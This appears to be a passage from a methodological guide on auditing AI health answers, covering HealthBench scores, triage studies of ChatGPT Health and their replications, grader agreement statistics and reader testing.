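The bound holds only if the sample is random, the answers are independent and the coders catch every diagnostic claim. If they catch only half, the bound for 300 answers doubles to 2%. Sending ten questions 30 times each also gives 300 answers, but the auditor learns little about other questions. A random sample will contain few emergencies, so the auditor should sample those and report their results separately. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor has to weight each group's rate by its share of real traffic.

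### HealthBench and the September 2026 rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, is the best-known test of AI answers to health questions. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). The model being tested answers the user's last message, and GPT-4.1 checks the answer against the criteria for that conversation. The score is the share of possible points the answer earns (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

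Three of its seven themes bear directly on phrasing: responding under uncertainty, seeking context and making emergency referrals. OpenAI also reports three other versions. HealthBench Hard contains difficult conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several doctors agreed on, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians. These are the scores in OpenAI's system cards, including a correction to the GPT-6 Astra results in September 2026:

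| Version | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.7 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 34.7 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Scores on the original test have hardly changed since GPT-5. OpenAI believes that the test is nearing a "noise ceiling", beyond which differences between models mean little, and recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress. That version is less relevant to an audit of consumer answers, since clinicians and patients need different wording.

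The scores in the table are adjusted for length because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. On the original HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a shorter answer gains points at the same rate. This can reverse a ranking. Among the eight models in the GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score (64.2) but the lowest adjusted score (50.9), with answers averaging 4,222 characters.

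A HealthBench score combines wording with accuracy, completeness and other qualities, so an auditor can't use it to determine how often a model makes diagnostic claims. But the conversations are public, so an auditor can run them through the model and code the answers for diagnostic claims separately. An outside auditor should also use a grader from another company, since OpenAI created the test, supplied the grader and reports its own models' scores.

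Jiang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping scores for seven areas separate, including accuracy, uncertainty, safety and communication. A generic "please consult a doctor", for example, gets a low score for uncertainty that stays visible even if the answer is accurate and clear. If a model could have asked for a piece of essential information and didn't, it normally scores at most 2 for seeking information, however many other questions it asked. Graders also flag dangerous errors separately, so clarity and friendliness can't make up for a missing emergency referral.

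The rubric suits a detailed reading of a few dozen answers better than a count of thousands. Jiang and colleagues recommend starting with 10 to 20 cases and expert annotation. Graders may find it hard to agree, since trained examiners using one of the teaching tools behind the rubric reached only fair-to-good agreement. A high uncertainty score for one answer doesn't mean the model is calibrated.

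### The tests of ChatGPT Health's triage advice

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used paired prompts to test how urgently the product told people to seek care. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether there were barriers to care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. This gave 60 cases in 16 versions each, or 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, and three doctors had set the right level for each case. For half of the cases, the doctors accepted only one level:

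| Right level of care | Answers at that level |
|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 48.4% |

The most widely reported result was that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 emergency answers, or 51.6%. Those 64 answers came from only four cases, each involving either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a further 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The 51.6% therefore can't serve as an estimate for emergencies in general.

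In paired comparisons of cases where doctors accepted either of two levels, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of answers when friends or family played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out important differences.

Another pair exposed a fault in the crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline. In both, a 27-year-old user said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when he described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when he added normal blood test results. Because the banner is part of the product, an auditor who tested only the model's text through the API could not have found the fault.

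Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the emergency result depended on the format of the questions. The original prompt required a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. They put the basic version of each of the 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in four formats. For the four emergency cases, these were the shares of ratings below emergency care:

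| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 20.8% | 50.0% |

In the bottom-right cell, every answer rated below emergency care was rated "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". The advice in these answers was usually to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a certain sign appeared. The scale had no level for "today", and the graders had to ignore the conditions, so they put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. About 60% of all free-text answers to the patient-style messages made urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have. An audit therefore needs a category for same-day care and a separate code for conditional referrals.

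Models can score better when they answer freely. In an earlier test with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of the 25 answers where it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 answers written in its own words.

The replication casts doubt on the 51.6% figure but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product, and had one doctor review a small sample of answers. The model also gave new answers for each format, so they couldn't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in its scoring. Some of the conditional referrals depended on a blood glucose or ketone reading, so they only help people who can take one or who follow the instruction for those who can't.

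OpenAI published its own evidence in June 2026, in a post that doesn't mention the triage study. It gave doctors unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, to write answers to health conversations. Another panel compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the doctors and found that it missed warning signs or needed referrals less often than they did. The post doesn't give rates for these faults, so readers can't tell how often the model still missed an emergency.

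OpenAI also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether the share fell from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%. Auditors should publish the number of failures and the number of answers along with the change.

### Other triage tests and their gaps

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, reports how often three models recommended too little urgency. Among 50 high-risk answers from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With samples this small, the 95% interval around ChatGPT's rate of 8% runs from about 2% to 19%, if the answers are independent.

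Auditors also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to find its worst errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots underrated. However, in *ELICITED* (2026), an interactive test based on health records, two models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, reported lower confidence when they placed patients from the two most urgent of five levels in the two least urgent.

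Law and finance lack a comparable public test of how assistants word their answers. Benchmarks exist for legal and financial knowledge, but a model that scores well on eviction law can still produce the answer "you'll win" for a tenant. Lawyers could write answer keys for a set of court notices, and coders would record whether each of the assistant's answers states the right deadline, predicts the result or recommends a defence. For investments, coders could apply the two tests in the EU definition of a personal recommendation. The answer keys would be harder to maintain than medical ones, because the right answer depends on where the user lives and changes when the law does.

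### Keyword counts and model graders

A keyword search is quick and anyone can repeat it, but diagnostic claims have no phrase in common. A search for "you have" finds "You have orthostatic hypotension", but also "Call an ambulance if you have chest pain". It misses "It's nothing to do with your heart". A search for "probably" doesn't show which claim the word qualifies. If a developer replaces one stock phrase with another, the count falls even though the meaning hasn't changed. Keyword searches are better suited to fixed phrases that should never appear, such as "As your doctor".

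A language model can judge meaning, but the auditor has to check it against people. The percentage of matching codes is a poor check when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose a doctor finds diagnostic claims in 20 of 1,000 answers. A model also flags 20, but only 10 are the same ones. The two agree on 980 answers, or 98%, although the model missed half of the claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

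κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.98, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.961. Kappa is therefore about 0.49, which gives a better idea of the problem than the observed agreement does.

Auditors should also report the grader's sensitivity and specificity, as researchers do for the PHQ-9. Suppose a grader catches 90% of diagnostic claims and correctly passes 98% of other answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers contain a diagnostic claim, it flags 90 of them and 198 of the rest. Only 31% of its flags are right, and the flagged share of 2.9% is nearly three times the true rate. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct the estimate:

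true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, that is 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, or 1%. To measure the grader's error rates, people should code the flagged answers, or a random sample of them, and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the grader's codes. Missed claims will be rare in the second sample, so the auditor can also add test answers known to contain diagnostic claims.

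Two model graders can disagree even about a simple question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to assign free-text answers to one of the four levels of care, and the models disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style cases. A doctor then coded a sample of 24 answers, weighted towards difficult ones. For 15 of them, the doctor's code differed from both graders' codes or fell outside the levels that the original study accepted.

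The researchers went back to those 15 cases and asked the doctor two questions. When asked what the answer literally recommended, the doctor agreed with at least one grader every time. When asked what level of care would be appropriate, the doctor made only 6 choices that the original study accepted. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about medicine. This is a good reason to code what an answer recommends separately from whether the recommendation is right, and to have several doctors set the standard.

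### Testing the answers on readers

Coders can tell whether an answer contains a conditional referral, but not whether a worried person will notice it or act on it. In the Oxford trial, the models' responses often included a relevant condition that participants then left out of their final answers, an omission that an audit of wording alone would have missed.

The auditor can test a few important pairs of wordings on people. One group reads "This is probably indigestion, but see a doctor if you're worried", and another reads an answer listing the signs that mean they should call an ambulance. Each person then says what they would do, how soon, and how likely they think a heart attack is. Half of each group should read about a dangerous case and half about a harmless one, because otherwise wording that sends everyone to hospital would look like a success.

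Such tests need more people than many experiments on readers have used. If 30% of readers choose emergency care after one version and 40% after the other, a study needs about 360 people per version for each case to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing every answer in an audit this way is too expensive, but it is affordable for the wordings that a model uses most often in emergencies and those that changed most from one release to the next.
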